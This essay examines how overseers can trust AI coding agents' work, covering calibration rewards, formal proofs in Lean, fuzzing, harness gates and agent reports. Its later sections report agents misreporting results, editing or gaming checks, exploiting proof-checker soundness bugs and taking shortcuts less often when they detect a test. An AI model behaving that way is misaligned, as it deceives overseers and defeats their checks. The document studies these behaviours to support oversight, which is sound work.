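The usual training for coding models may itself encourage overconfidence. If a model earns 1 point when its code passes and 0 when it fails, whatever confidence it states, it has nothing to gain from admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to

y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the probability of success that the model states. The second term is the Brier score, a penalty for the distance between the estimate and the outcome.

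If the true chance of success is p and the model's stated confidence is q, the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. A model that succeeds 35% of the time and outputs a confidence of 73% loses 0.37 points on average. If it outputs 35%, it loses 0.23. The model still scores highest by being right, so failing on purpose to be predictable would not raise its score.

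Damani and colleagues found that this improved calibration without reducing accuracy. They tested it on question answering and mathematics, where checking an answer is fairly simple. For code, y usually comes from a test suite, so the model learns to predict how often its code will pass the tests. If 5% of wrong programs pass, even an accurate prediction of passing will overstate the chance that such a program is correct. The labels for recalibration and for probes have the same weakness, so all three methods still need a tester that can catch the faults the agent misses.

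## What does a formal proof show that tests cannot?

In a 1972 lecture, Dijkstra argued that testing can never show the absence of bugs, so programmers should develop a proof of correctness together with the program. Few did, because proofs took too long to write. *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026) reports that the engineers who verified seL4, a small operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code. It also describes language models proving four properties of a new function in about 20 minutes, for a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

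### What a proof checker checks

To prove a program correct, someone first writes the specification as a mathematical statement about the program. A person or a model then derives that statement, step by step, from the program's definition. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), checks every step with a small program called the kernel. The check doesn't depend on who found the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

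For the sign-up form, the specification could be that for every whole number n from 0 upwards, the form accepts n exactly when n is at least 18. If the code reads `age > 18`, this statement is false, so it cannot be proved. A tester finds the fault only by trying 18. A proof must cover every age, so an attempt to prove the statement fails at 18 even if nobody had thought of that case.

A formal proof can show that code meets its specification for every input the specification covers, but not that the specification is correct. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) introduces proof with a function called `add`, defined as a + b, and a theorem that it returns a + b for all natural numbers. No test suite could cover that many cases. But the specification repeats the code, so if a programmer had mistakenly typed a − b in both places, the proof would still be valid.

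The function in ImperialViolet's experiment builds a table that decompressors for the Zstandard format use to turn bits into symbols. The format's published description includes three sample tables, which became unit tests. The models proved four properties of every table the function returns, including that it has the right size and each entry leads only to valid entries. However, a function that always reported an error would also satisfy all four properties, because it would never return a table. The unit tests rule out such a function, and the proof covers the many tables that the tests don't check.

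Proofs can also cover behaviour that doesn't appear in the output. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026) gives the example of encryption code whose running time depends slightly on the secret key, which can let an attacker work out the key. The code gives the right answers, so it passes every test of its output. An attempt to prove that the running time doesn't depend on the key would fail, if the mathematical model of the computer includes timing.

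Every such proof also has a trusted computing base, the software and hardware that it assumes to be correct. This usually includes the kernel, the compiler that turns the program into machine code, the operating system and the processor.

### Two old objections

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. (De Millo and Lipton had helped to introduce mutation testing a year earlier.) The three argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use the result, which exposes many mistakes, and not just because someone has written a proof down. Nobody would do this for proofs about programs, they said, because those proofs are long and dull. They also pointed out that the specification of a real system can be as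 complicated as the program and changes just as often.

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer objected on philosophical grounds that a proof is about an abstract object, whereas a running program is a physical process in a machine. Logic can establish what an ideal machine would do with the program, but only observation can show that a real computer behaves like the ideal one. Fetzer concluded that nobody can prove how a program will perform when it runs.

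Proof assistants largely address the complaint that nobody will read the proofs. A kernel of a few thousand lines can check millions of tedious steps, so experts can concentrate on examining the kernel. But a kernel can't detect that the theorem isn't the one people wanted, as a mathematician reading the proof could. People still have to read and argue about the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

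The usual reply to Fetzer is to accept his point and claim only that a proof shows the program is correct if the compiler, processor and other trusted parts behave as described. That is still valuable because many programs share these parts, so engineers can test them once for all the programs. Tests of a single program also depend on the machine that runs them, and they cover far fewer inputs than a proof does.

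Tests of verified software have supported both objections. Researchers have found most of the faults in the specifications and the trusted computing base.

### A compression library written and proved by agents

In early 2026, Kim Morrison, who works at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude agents write lean-zip, a Lean version of the C compression library zlib, and prove theorems about it. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* reports about 660 agent sessions and 653 accepted changes between 19 February and 22 April.

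The agents first wrote a readable implementation, which passed zlib's existing test suite. They then proved its main theorem, that compressing any data smaller than 1 gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) at any compression level and then decompressing it returns the original data. De Moura describes the size limit as a by-product of how the agent built the proof, not a limit of the method. A later version of the theorem, published by Lean's developers, lets the caller choose the maximum output size and covers all data up to that size.

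This is called a round-trip theorem. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it, even though they compress nothing. The agents also proved round-trip theorems for gzip and for DEFLATE, the compression method inside both formats, but the same pair would satisfy those too.

To rule out a decompressor that returns its input unchanged, a theorem has to compare the decompressor with a separate description of the format. Senjak (2018) wrote such a description of DEFLATE in Coq, along with a compressor, and proved that the compressor was the inverse of the decompressor. Returning the input unchanged would contradict the description for almost any compressed file. The description itself can't be proved correct, because the official standard is in English, so Senjak tested the description on a collection of files.

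lean-zip's proofs also cover Huffman codes, which give common symbols shorter codes, and the checksums that detect damaged files. Such theorems exclude the useless pair only if they apply to what the whole decompressor does with a compressed file, since a library could contain a perfect Huffman decoder and never call it. A test settles the matter more simply. A function that returns its input unchanged can't open a file that ordinary zlib has compressed.

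The round-trip theorem also applies only to files that lean-zip's compressor created. A decompressor often has to read files from strangers, and some of those are damaged or designed to crash it.

### 106 million attempts to break it

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent test lean-zip on such files (Gopinathan, 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). Gopinathan first removed all the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not know the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, based on past attacks on zlib. Memory checkers monitored the code for reads and writes outside its own data.

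In 105,823,818 runs, the agent found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code. It did find two faults elsewhere:

- lean-zip's archive parser, which reads ZIP files, believed whatever size a file's header claimed. A tiny file claiming to hold an enormous amount of data made the program run out of memory and crash. The agents had proved no theorems about this parser.
- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program, could reserve far too little memory when a program asked for an extremely large amount, and then write past the end of it. Every version of Lean had this fault. The runtime is part of the trusted computing base, so no theorem about lean-zip could have revealed it. Lean's developers had a repair under review when Gopinathan updated the article.

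By the rule of three, 106 million clean runs put the rate of memory faults in lean-zip's own code below about 2.8 in 100 million, for inputs like the ones these fuzzers made. That result alone would not be remarkable, because the C version of zlib had also run on a billion generated inputs without crashing before Trail of Bits used an AI model to write new fuzzers for it. The release notes in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* now list several memory faults as fixed, some with Trail of Bits' reference numbers. One function could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer.

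The round-trip theorem probably explains only part of lean-zip's better result. Lean normally requires a program either to prove that an array position exists or to check it while running, so ordinary Lean code avoids most memory faults even without further proofs. A program written in a memory-safe language without proofs might have done about as well in this experiment, which looked mainly for crashes and memory faults. The theorem also guarantees that the decompressed data is correct, which a fuzzer that detects crashes would not check.

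### Where verified software has failed

Two earlier studies found a similar pattern in larger systems. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues included it when they tested compilers with Csmith. They reported more than 325 bugs in total, and every compiler, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code at some point.

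The wrong-code bugs that Csmith found in CompCert were all in parts without a proof. Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested, where most optimizations happen, but none in CompCert's verified middle stages. By early 2011, CompCert's developers had fixed the reported bugs, and Csmith had found no further wrong-code bugs in the development version after about six years of processor time. This is unusually good evidence for the value of proof because Csmith was designed to stress the part of the compiler that CompCert's developers had verified.

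In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems of this kind, in which several computers have to stay consistent even when messages arrive late or machines fail. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code, including some that crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, although protocol bugs are common in unverified systems.

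| Verified software | Faults found in the proved code | Faults found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | No wrong-code bugs | Wrong-code bugs in the unproved parts |
| Three distributed systems | No protocol bugs | 11 in code connecting the system to its surroundings, 3 in specifications, 2 in verification tools |
| lean-zip | No memory faults | 1 in an unverified parser, 1 in Lean's runtime |

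The 11 bugs in connecting code came from wrong assumptions about things like the network and the file system. A proof might assume, for example, that data written to a disk is still complete after a crash. Conventional tests that ran the whole system under realistic conditions could have found many of these bugs.

Errors in a specification can last longer because the code and the proof both match the faulty specification. Rabia, a method for getting several computers to agree on a value, had already been verified with two tools when a group led by Ilya Sergey verified it again with a third, Veil. According to De Moura, the group noticed an inconsistency in the earlier verification that neither of the first two tools had revealed.

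The table shows that testers found few or no faults in proved code. Like any other clean test run, this doesn't establish that the code has no faults. But the proof gives an independent reason to expect the same result on inputs nobody tried.

### When the checker accepts a false proof

De Moura, who created Lean, wrote in February 2026 that with enough effort an AI system could fit its code to any fixed testing strategy, whereas "a proof cannot be gamed". But Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, is also a tester because it accepts or rejects a model's work, and it can accept an invalid proof.

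On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof with full checking switched on, and Lean listed no axioms that it depended on. As Brossard (2026) recounts in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel, and the same flaw made it possible to prove any statement, including 0 = 1.

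Gopinathan identified the flaw on 28 July. De Moura submitted a repair the same day, and it was in Lean's experimental release on the 29th. The flaw affected every version up to 4.31.0, the latest stable release at the time. Brossard advised organisations that rely on Lean proofs for security to recheck those proofs with the repaired kernel.

Triggering the flaw took a carefully constructed program that ran inside Lean, so someone writing an honest proof was very unlikely to do it by accident. A model under pressure to produce a proof is more likely to trigger it. "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels," de Moura commented, and he expected more cases. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max and Thomas bet $256 on a related prediction. Max bet that it would come true, partly because reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful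 results, keeps producing models that cheat.

The fault that Trail of Bits reported in September was outside the kernel. Lean can speed up a proof by running compiled code and accepting the answer. For one low-level function that extracts part of a text, the compiled code could give a different answer from the function's mathematical definition. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this mismatch to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers merged a repair for the associated memory fault about three hours after the report and fixed the mismatch within five days. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 are affected, and the repair is in the test release of 4.34.0.

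Lean adds an extra axiom whenever a proof relies on compiled code, so anyone who read the list of axioms behind the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could have spotted the problem. A team can reject all proofs with unexpected axioms, which would have stopped that proof but not the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

Independent checkers are another defence. Programmers have written several alternative kernels for Lean in different programming languages, and Lean's developers host them on a public site where anyone can submit another. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. Like other differential testing, this comparison can miss mistakes that the programs share. Nanoda, an independently written kernel, also accepted the Collatz disproof.

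A second kernel still makes it less likely that an invalid proof will be accepted, since most mistakes in one program won't be in the other. But it only checks the proof. If the theorem is too weak or describes the wrong behaviour, every kernel will correctly accept a valid proof of it.

### Telling an agent to use formal tools

lean-zip shows that agents can write large proofs when someone has chosen a useful theorem. Dan Luu (2026), in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, examined what they do when the prompt only names a tool. The agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had to write a Zstandard implementation in Rust from the published standard. Most prompts added a short instruction such as "Use Lean 4", "Use property-based testing" or, as a joke, "Make no mistakes". Luu tried 26 prompts, including one with no added instruction, and four longer sets of testing advice. Each had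 80 runs at each of two effort levels, and Luu compared how often the finished program passed every one of a set of hidden tests.

None of the instructions did much better than the others, and giving no instruction did better than average. At the higher effort level, fuzzing and similar methods did slightly better on average than formal tools. Luu warned against taking the exact ranking seriously, because "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher than no instruction even though the agents behaved no differently.

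The formal tools helped so little because of how the agents used them. Agents told to use Verus, which can prove properties of Rust code, didn't apply it to the code they had written. They proved general facts about arithmetic, and some of their theorems merely repeated their own assumptions, so they would hold whatever the code did. The Lean agents also proved mostly arithmetic and avoided the parts of the format where bugs were likely. Another group was told to use solvers, programs that search automatically for proofs or counterexamples. Many agents in the experiment used the wrong operation to combine two numbers in one formula. Agents in the solver group proved properties related to that formula but still put the wrong version in their code.

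Agents told to use other techniques had similar problems. Only 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs generated random inputs with a realistic structure, but five of those found real bugs. In the other runs, most inputs were invalid, so the program rejected them at once. In the differential testing runs, no agent wrote two complete implementations. Agents usually wrote the same piece of code twice, with the same mistake in both copies. Kani, a tool that exhaustively checks Rust code within set limits, led agents to fix a significant bug in one of 160 runs.

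Luu found much the same with 40 runs of each prompt on IMAP, a protocol for reading email. Before the experiment, Luu had given slightly better than even odds that formal tools would not improve the results. The prediction was right, but Luu had expected good proofs and good tests to be about equally effective, and the agents hardly used either. The comparison therefore measures the effect of naming a technique in a prompt and shows little about how well the technique works when used skillfully. For an overseer, "the agent used Lean" is not evidence of correctness unless someone has read the theorems and checked that they apply to the code.

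### People write the specification, agents write the proof

Some teams don't let agents decide what must be proved. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents proved properties of existing C code from a widely used compression library. People controlled the specifications and approved any changes to them, and Rocq checked the proofs. The work on one function took 1,595 agent sessions.

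The project produced 22 theorems, each showing that a function handles memory safely and that, if it finishes, its result matches the specification. Each theorem holds only if the function is called under certain conditions and the functions it relies on behave as described. Attempting the proofs also exposed undefined behaviour in the original code when it received no input.

Larger projects are harder to divide. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how one researcher, directing parallel coding agents, moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The agents' work remained interdependent even though each had its own module, because the definitions and proofs in a verified compiler rely on one another. A poor definition can affect many other agents' work before anyone notices. Lean's kernel can check that the proofs follow from the definitions, but people still have to check that the new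 definitions describe the same compiler and C language as the old ones.

### Proving a model and testing the real code against it

Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services for writing rules about who may do what, such as who may open a file. Its developers use both proofs and very large numbers of tests. They write the production code in Rust and keep a separate model of it in Lean, about a tenth as long. They have proved several theorems about the model, including that it denies a request if any rule forbids it, even if other rules permit it, and that it allows a request only if some rule explicitly permits it.

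These theorems are about the model, so a mistake in the Rust code could still give the wrong person access. To look for such mistakes, the developers run about 100 million random tests every night, giving each input to both the model and the Rust code and comparing the answers. The Lean model takes about 5 microseconds per test and the Rust code about 7, so a night's tests need around 20 minutes of computing time. The developers can't release a new version of Cedar unless the model, the proofs and the tests are up to date.

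Testers often have trouble knowing the right answer, but the model can supply one for any request, and its theorems make it more trustworthy than an ordinary second implementation. For example, if both programs allowed the same forbidden request, comparing them would miss the error, but the theorem about forbidden requests guarantees that the model never allows one. The two programs can still share a mistake in behavior the theorems don't cover.

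If the random tests are independent, a night of them with no disagreements puts the rate of disagreement between model and code below about 3 in 100 million, but only for requests like those the generator makes. Microsoft verifies SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, without a hand-written model. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code itself into Lean, and the engineers prove theorems about the translation. They don't need random tests to check that a model matches the code, but they do have to trust Aeneas to translate the code correctly.

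## What should a coding agent tell its overseer when it stops?

A coding agent usually ends a task by briefly summarizing its changes and stating that the tests pass. The overseer has to decide from this summary whether to accept the work, but the agent rarely reports how many attempts failed first, whether it edited any tests, or which parts of the request remain untested.

Engineers have tried three ways to improve on such summaries. Some use an independent check, rather than the agent's opinion, to decide when the work is done. Others ask the agent for a probability that the work is right. Safety engineers write an assurance case, which sets out claims, evidence and remaining doubts.

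### A gate that ignores the agent's claim

In most current agent frameworks, a step ends when the agent reports that it has finished. In August 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published a harness (the software that runs a model in a loop) whose documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration". Bhardwaj and colleagues note that, according to the documentation, no independent evaluator checks the agent's claim and DeepSeek has left adding one for later.

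*Bounded Loops* replaces the claim with a contract between a worker (the agent), a gate that decides whether the agent's work passes, and a budget that limits how long the agent can keep trying.

The worker and the gate can't change each other's files. Before the run, whoever writes the loop lists the files the worker must not touch, including the gate's code and its reference data. If any of them changes during the worker's turn, the run ends at once. The gate changes nothing and doesn't read the worker's transcript, so a persuasive account of the work can't influence it. A test suite in the same repository as the code usually doesn't meet these conditions, because an agent that can edit the code can often edit the tests too.

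After each attempt, the harness logs a record with the gate's verdict, the decision that followed, the budget used so far and a hash of the previous record (a short fingerprint computed from its contents). If someone later edits an old record, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. An outsider with a copy of the run's folder can check for such edits, but a person who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the hashes.

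The log also records the worker's own claim, but the procedure never reads it. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that a run can't end as "done" unless the log has a gate verdict for every step. They also describe a test that pairs a worker that always claims success with a gate that always refuses. To pass, the run must use up its budget and stop without ending as "done".

The budget sets a maximum number of attempts. It can also end a run early after several attempts without progress, and the harness measures progress from the gate's evidence, not from the worker's account. Larger projects need one more limit. When a late step fails, the harness may send the work back to an earlier step and restore the attempts of that step and those that depend on it. If every step had its own limit on such repairs, two steps could send work back to each other forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore set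 one limit, R, for the whole run, which gives a maximum of

(R + 1) × (the sum of the attempts allowed for each step)

With three steps, five attempts per step and R = 2, the run can make at most 45 attempts, and the overseer knows this before the run starts. The harness also reserves part of the time limit for a written handoff, so a worker that runs out of time can still report where it stopped.

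### Failed work and broken checkers

Suppose the gate reads a data file that turns out to be malformed. If the worker wrote the file, the worker should receive the error and try again. If the file is the gate's own reference data, another attempt is pointless because the worker isn't allowed to change it. The error message may be the same in both cases.

Bhardwaj and colleagues settle the matter by ownership. The list of protected files already records who is responsible for each file, so the harness doesn't have to guess when something goes wrong. The gate returns one of three verdicts:

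- "Pass" means that the gate examined the work and its condition holds.
- "Reject" means that the condition doesn't hold, or that the worker's file is empty or malformed in a way that prevents it from holding.
- "Incapacity" means that the gate could not judge the work, because somebody called it incorrectly or one of its own files is missing or unreadable.

Before they wrote this rule down, 24 of their checkers returned the code for "unable to check" when the worker's file was empty, meaningless or malformed, so runs ended with an error even though the worker could have corrected the file. An overseer needs to respond differently when the agent fails than when the checker breaks, and a single word such as "unsuccessful" doesn't distinguish the two.

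The log shows only that the gate gave a verdict, which may be wrong, as it was for 23.3% of the newly damaged work in the experiment. Separating the gate from the code also doesn't make their errors independent. If the same model wrote both, they can contain the same misreading even though neither can edit the other.

Some requirements are hard to turn into a fixed check, so a model may have to judge whether the work meets them. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow this only if the work must also pass a deterministic gate. Adding the model then can't increase the number of false accepts, even if the worker can easily persuade it. The model can, however, cause more correct work to be rejected. Somebody also has to write the deterministic gate, and most requests to coding agents don't include one.

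### A probability and the decision that depends on it

A gate gives the same "pass" to a safe change and a doubtful one. A stated probability could help an overseer tell them apart, though how much it helps depends on the decision the overseer has to make. Damani and colleagues, for example, trained models to give honest probabilities for this reason.

Suppose a review costs C, catches a share d of faulty changes, and saves a loss of L each time it catches one. If the change is right with probability p, the review saves (1 − p)dL on average. It is worth doing when this exceeds C, or when

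p < 1 − C/(dL)

If a review costs $100 and catches half of faulty changes, and each missed fault costs $4,000, the overseer should review every change whose probability of being correct is below a threshold of 95%. GPT-5.2-Codex could barely tell its successes from its failures, so after recalibration most of its estimates would lie near 35%. The overseer would review nearly everything, just as they would without the estimates. Estimates save work only if some fall on each side of the threshold and the agent's past changes with higher estimates were correct more often.

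The probability also has to refer to a definite event. "90% likely to be correct" might mean that the code will pass a hidden test suite, that a maintainer will merge it unchanged, or that no user will report a fault within a month. METR found that changes needed more work even after passing every human-written test, so a track record on one of these events is weak support for a forecast about another.

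An agent should report why it is uncertain along with how confident it is, because even a good probability doesn't show a reviewer where to look. For example, if it is 70% confident because it couldn't test the database code, it should say that the database code is untested.

### An assurance case for the compiler

Safety engineers write assurance cases for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. They start with a claim about the whole system, divide it into smaller claims and support each with evidence. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and later papers, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter form. They want the steps of the argument to be deductive as far as possible, so that the main claim must be true if the smaller ones are. They also want the writers to look actively for *defeaters*, reasons why the argument might fail, and to record how they dealt with each.

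For the repaired C compiler, the main claim might be that it correctly translates the programs its users write. The case could divide those programs into two groups, those similar to what Csmith and YARPGen generate and all the others. The two clean nights of testing support the claim for the first group. A defeater is easy to find for the second group, because nearly all real C programs use strings and neither tool generates them.

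The writers could test programs with strings or narrow the main claim to programs without them. Otherwise the problem stays in the case as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some doubts will remain, but somebody has to decide knowingly that the risk is acceptable and record the decision.

They also ask how much weight each piece of evidence gives to a claim. I. J. Good, who worked with Turing on the naval codes, proposed measuring this with the logarithm of

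(chance of the evidence if the claim is true) / (chance of the evidence if it is false)

A compiler that fails on one Csmith program in a million has an 82% chance of passing 200,000 of them without a failure. For a compiler that fails on one in 10,000, the chance is about 2 in a billion. A clean overnight run of that size is therefore about 400 million times as likely under the lower failure rate, which makes it very strong evidence for that rate over the higher one. But a compiler that mishandles strings would pass the same run about as easily as one that handles them correctly, so the run is almost no evidence about string handling.

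Assurance cases take a lot of work, and their writers usually want the system approved. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. People had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway. A coding agent can write a fluent case in seconds, which removes most of the work but also makes empty paperwork easier to produce.

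### What belongs in the report

A practical report can combine the three approaches. The agent may hand over the work if it passes the gate, a short assurance case explains how far the overseer can trust that result, and the probability comes last, with its track record. An item belongs in the report if a different answer would change what the overseer should conclude.

The agent should report the stopping rule set before the run began and the event that ended the run. An agent that stopped because it ran out of money may still have been finding a new fault every hour. If the agent could choose when to stop, it may have stopped at the first batch of tests that happened to pass.

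The agent should report the **tests run since the last change**, because only these count toward a clean run. It should also report who or what wrote them and which oracle they used, because both limit what the overseer can conclude from the run.

The agent should report how many attempts it made, including those it abandoned, because a pass after many failures is weaker evidence that the code is correct than a pass on the first attempt. A list of the faults is also useful, because a run of similar faults suggests that the agent has misunderstood part of the task.

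The agent should tell its overseer about every edit it made to the tests or specification, and why it made each one. An agent can get a passing run by weakening the test that failed, but a complete ban on edits would be too strict, because a new request sometimes makes an old test wrong.

The list of surviving mutants is more useful than the mutation score because each survivor can point to a missing test. The agent should also say whether it wrote its tests after seeing the mutants, since that makes the score less informative.

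Held-out tests lose some of their value with each use, so the agent should report the number of earlier submissions and what it learned from each.

When an agent reports that code is "verified with Lean", it may have proved only a theorem that restates the code. The overseer needs each theorem in plain words, the part of the program it covers, and the compilers, libraries and other components that the proof assumes are correct.

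The hardest thing for the agent to report is what nobody examined, because it can't list a requirement it never noticed. It can at least go through the request line by line and mark each requirement as tested, proved or neither. Someone who knows the purpose of the work can then look for requirements missing from the list.

The agent should report its probability estimate, the event the estimate refers to, and its results on similar tasks. If it has no record of such results, it should say so.

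The harness can fill in most of these items from its own logs, including which rule fired, which tests ran after the last edit and which files changed. Asking the agent for them instead would introduce the self-attestation that Bhardwaj and colleagues found in their own checks. The overseer has to rely on the agent mainly for the assumptions, the gaps and the probability.

### The report for the repaired C compiler

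Regehr did not ask Codex for a report of this kind, but his account and the project's README supply much of one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stopping rule | An overnight YARPGen run without a miscompilation, followed by one with Csmith. Whether Regehr chose the lengths in advance is unknown. |
| Tests since the last change | About 200,000 random programs from each tool. Whether anyone reran the compiler's original test suites is unknown. |
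| Failures and repairs | 11 repairs, plus one bad repair that Regehr threw away. The total number of failing programs is unknown. |
| Changes to tests or specification | Regehr asked for regression tests with the repairs. Whether Codex edited any older tests is unknown. |
| Surviving mutants | Unknown |
| Held-out results | No miscompilations in the Csmith run, which puts the rate below 2.3 in 100,000 such programs with 99% confidence |
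| Proved | Nothing |
| Assumed | Each test program had exactly one meaning, and the comparison did not miss errors shared by several compilers |
| Not examined by either tool | Strings, dynamic memory and the rejection of invalid programs. The fault in `_Atomic` remains. |
| Probability | None stated. A uniform prior gives about 1 in 200,000 for a miscompilation of the next Csmith program. There is no track record. |

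"Eleven repairs and 400,000 clean tests" would be an accurate summary of the same work, but many readers would take it to mean that the compiler was ready to use. From the longer report, they can see why they should wait and what to check next. Reading the source history would show whether Codex changed older tests. Rerunning the original suites and rebuilding programs such as SQLite would show whether the repairs broke anything, and would also test some string handling.

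The agent should take particular care when reporting the probability, which looks reassuring but applies only to random programs from one tool, not to a user's project.

### How often agents misreport their work

When only the agent can supply an item, the overseer has to consider whether the agent reports it honestly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes using an automated classifier to search training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On a set of environments shared with earlier models, the classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6.

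The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rate is probably higher. It also measures only lying. An agent that misreads a request, runs its own tests and accurately reports that they passed hasn't lied, but the overseer still receives faulty code. In BOBA, the agents claimed success in most of their failures, which is compatible with a rate of 0.18% if most of those claims were honest mistakes.

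Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions in which one model probed another's behaviour. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier models did. However, the models that did the probing and judging were versions of Claude Mythos 5, which is closely related to Mythos 5.1 and may miss the same things. Anthropic lists very long tasks among the audit's blind spots, and overseers need reports most on those tasks.

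But Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When the operator's instructions told it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. On MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, it stuck to its beliefs 85% of the time, compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5. MASK doesn't test reports on code, but the result is a reason to check whether an agent's instructions encourage it to report good news. An instruction to "finish with a confident summary" could affect what the agent tells the overseer.

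Weak work can also go unreported when the agent makes no explicit false claim. An agent could put little effort into a task and then accurately describe the poor solution it produced. Anthropic's classifier would not flag such a report, because it detects only contradictions between the report and the work.

### A summary that misled its reader

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, on environments that tempt agents to take forbidden shortcuts. The model seemed to cheat in almost none of them. The automatic grader flagged some runs, but peralice skimmed them and suspected that the grader had bugs, because the model's account of its solutions looked honest.

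The grader was right. Fable 5.2's summary of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. The reader at first believed this plausible summary over the grader's independent verdict. The example comes from a couple of days' work that peralice calls tentative, so it is better evidence that such a mistake can happen than of how often it does.

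The same experiments suggest that honesty tests can overstate how honest a model is in ordinary use, because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

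Anthropic's own analysis of Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, supports a similar conclusion. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states and found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, nobody can correct the honesty scores for this awareness.

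An honest agent may also emphasise the wrong things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated" in a biology exercise about novelty and about which technical details mattered most. If a coding agent has the same weakness, it could bury the important caveat in a list of twenty true ones. Reporting a fixed set of items helps a little, because the overseer knows where to find each kind of information.

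### What reviewers do with a report

The overseer also needs time to read. Suppose a firm's developers start using coding agents and propose twice as many code changes as before, and the firm later reverts the same share of them.

That would be fairly good news about quality, but a team reverts only the changes whose faults it notices, and the number of reverted changes would still double. Each reviewer would also have twice as many changes to check, unless the firm added reviewers or automated some of the reviewing. A long report on every change would add to that work.

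Length can mislead readers as well as tire them. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to judge whether a model's answers to test questions were right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

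An AI system that admits doubt can help people make better decisions. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers, apparently because they relied less on its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

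Confidence scores have a more mixed record. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), they helped people trust a model's more reliable predictions more, but did not make people's final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people may also need knowledge that the model lacks. A code reviewer often has such knowledge. The shop's owner, for example, knows whether the discount applies to every third item or to the whole order. The owner can correct the agent's reading of the rule if the report states it, but not if the report gives only a confidence of 70%.

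The closest evidence about code comes from *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a study in which 30 programmers received code completions with some parts highlighted. They worked faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights marked the parts that a separate model predicted they would edit. Highlighting the parts to which the code-writing model had assigned a low probability was no better than no highlighting. Directing reviewers to specific parts of the code can therefore help, but the generator's own uncertainty may pick out the wrong parts.

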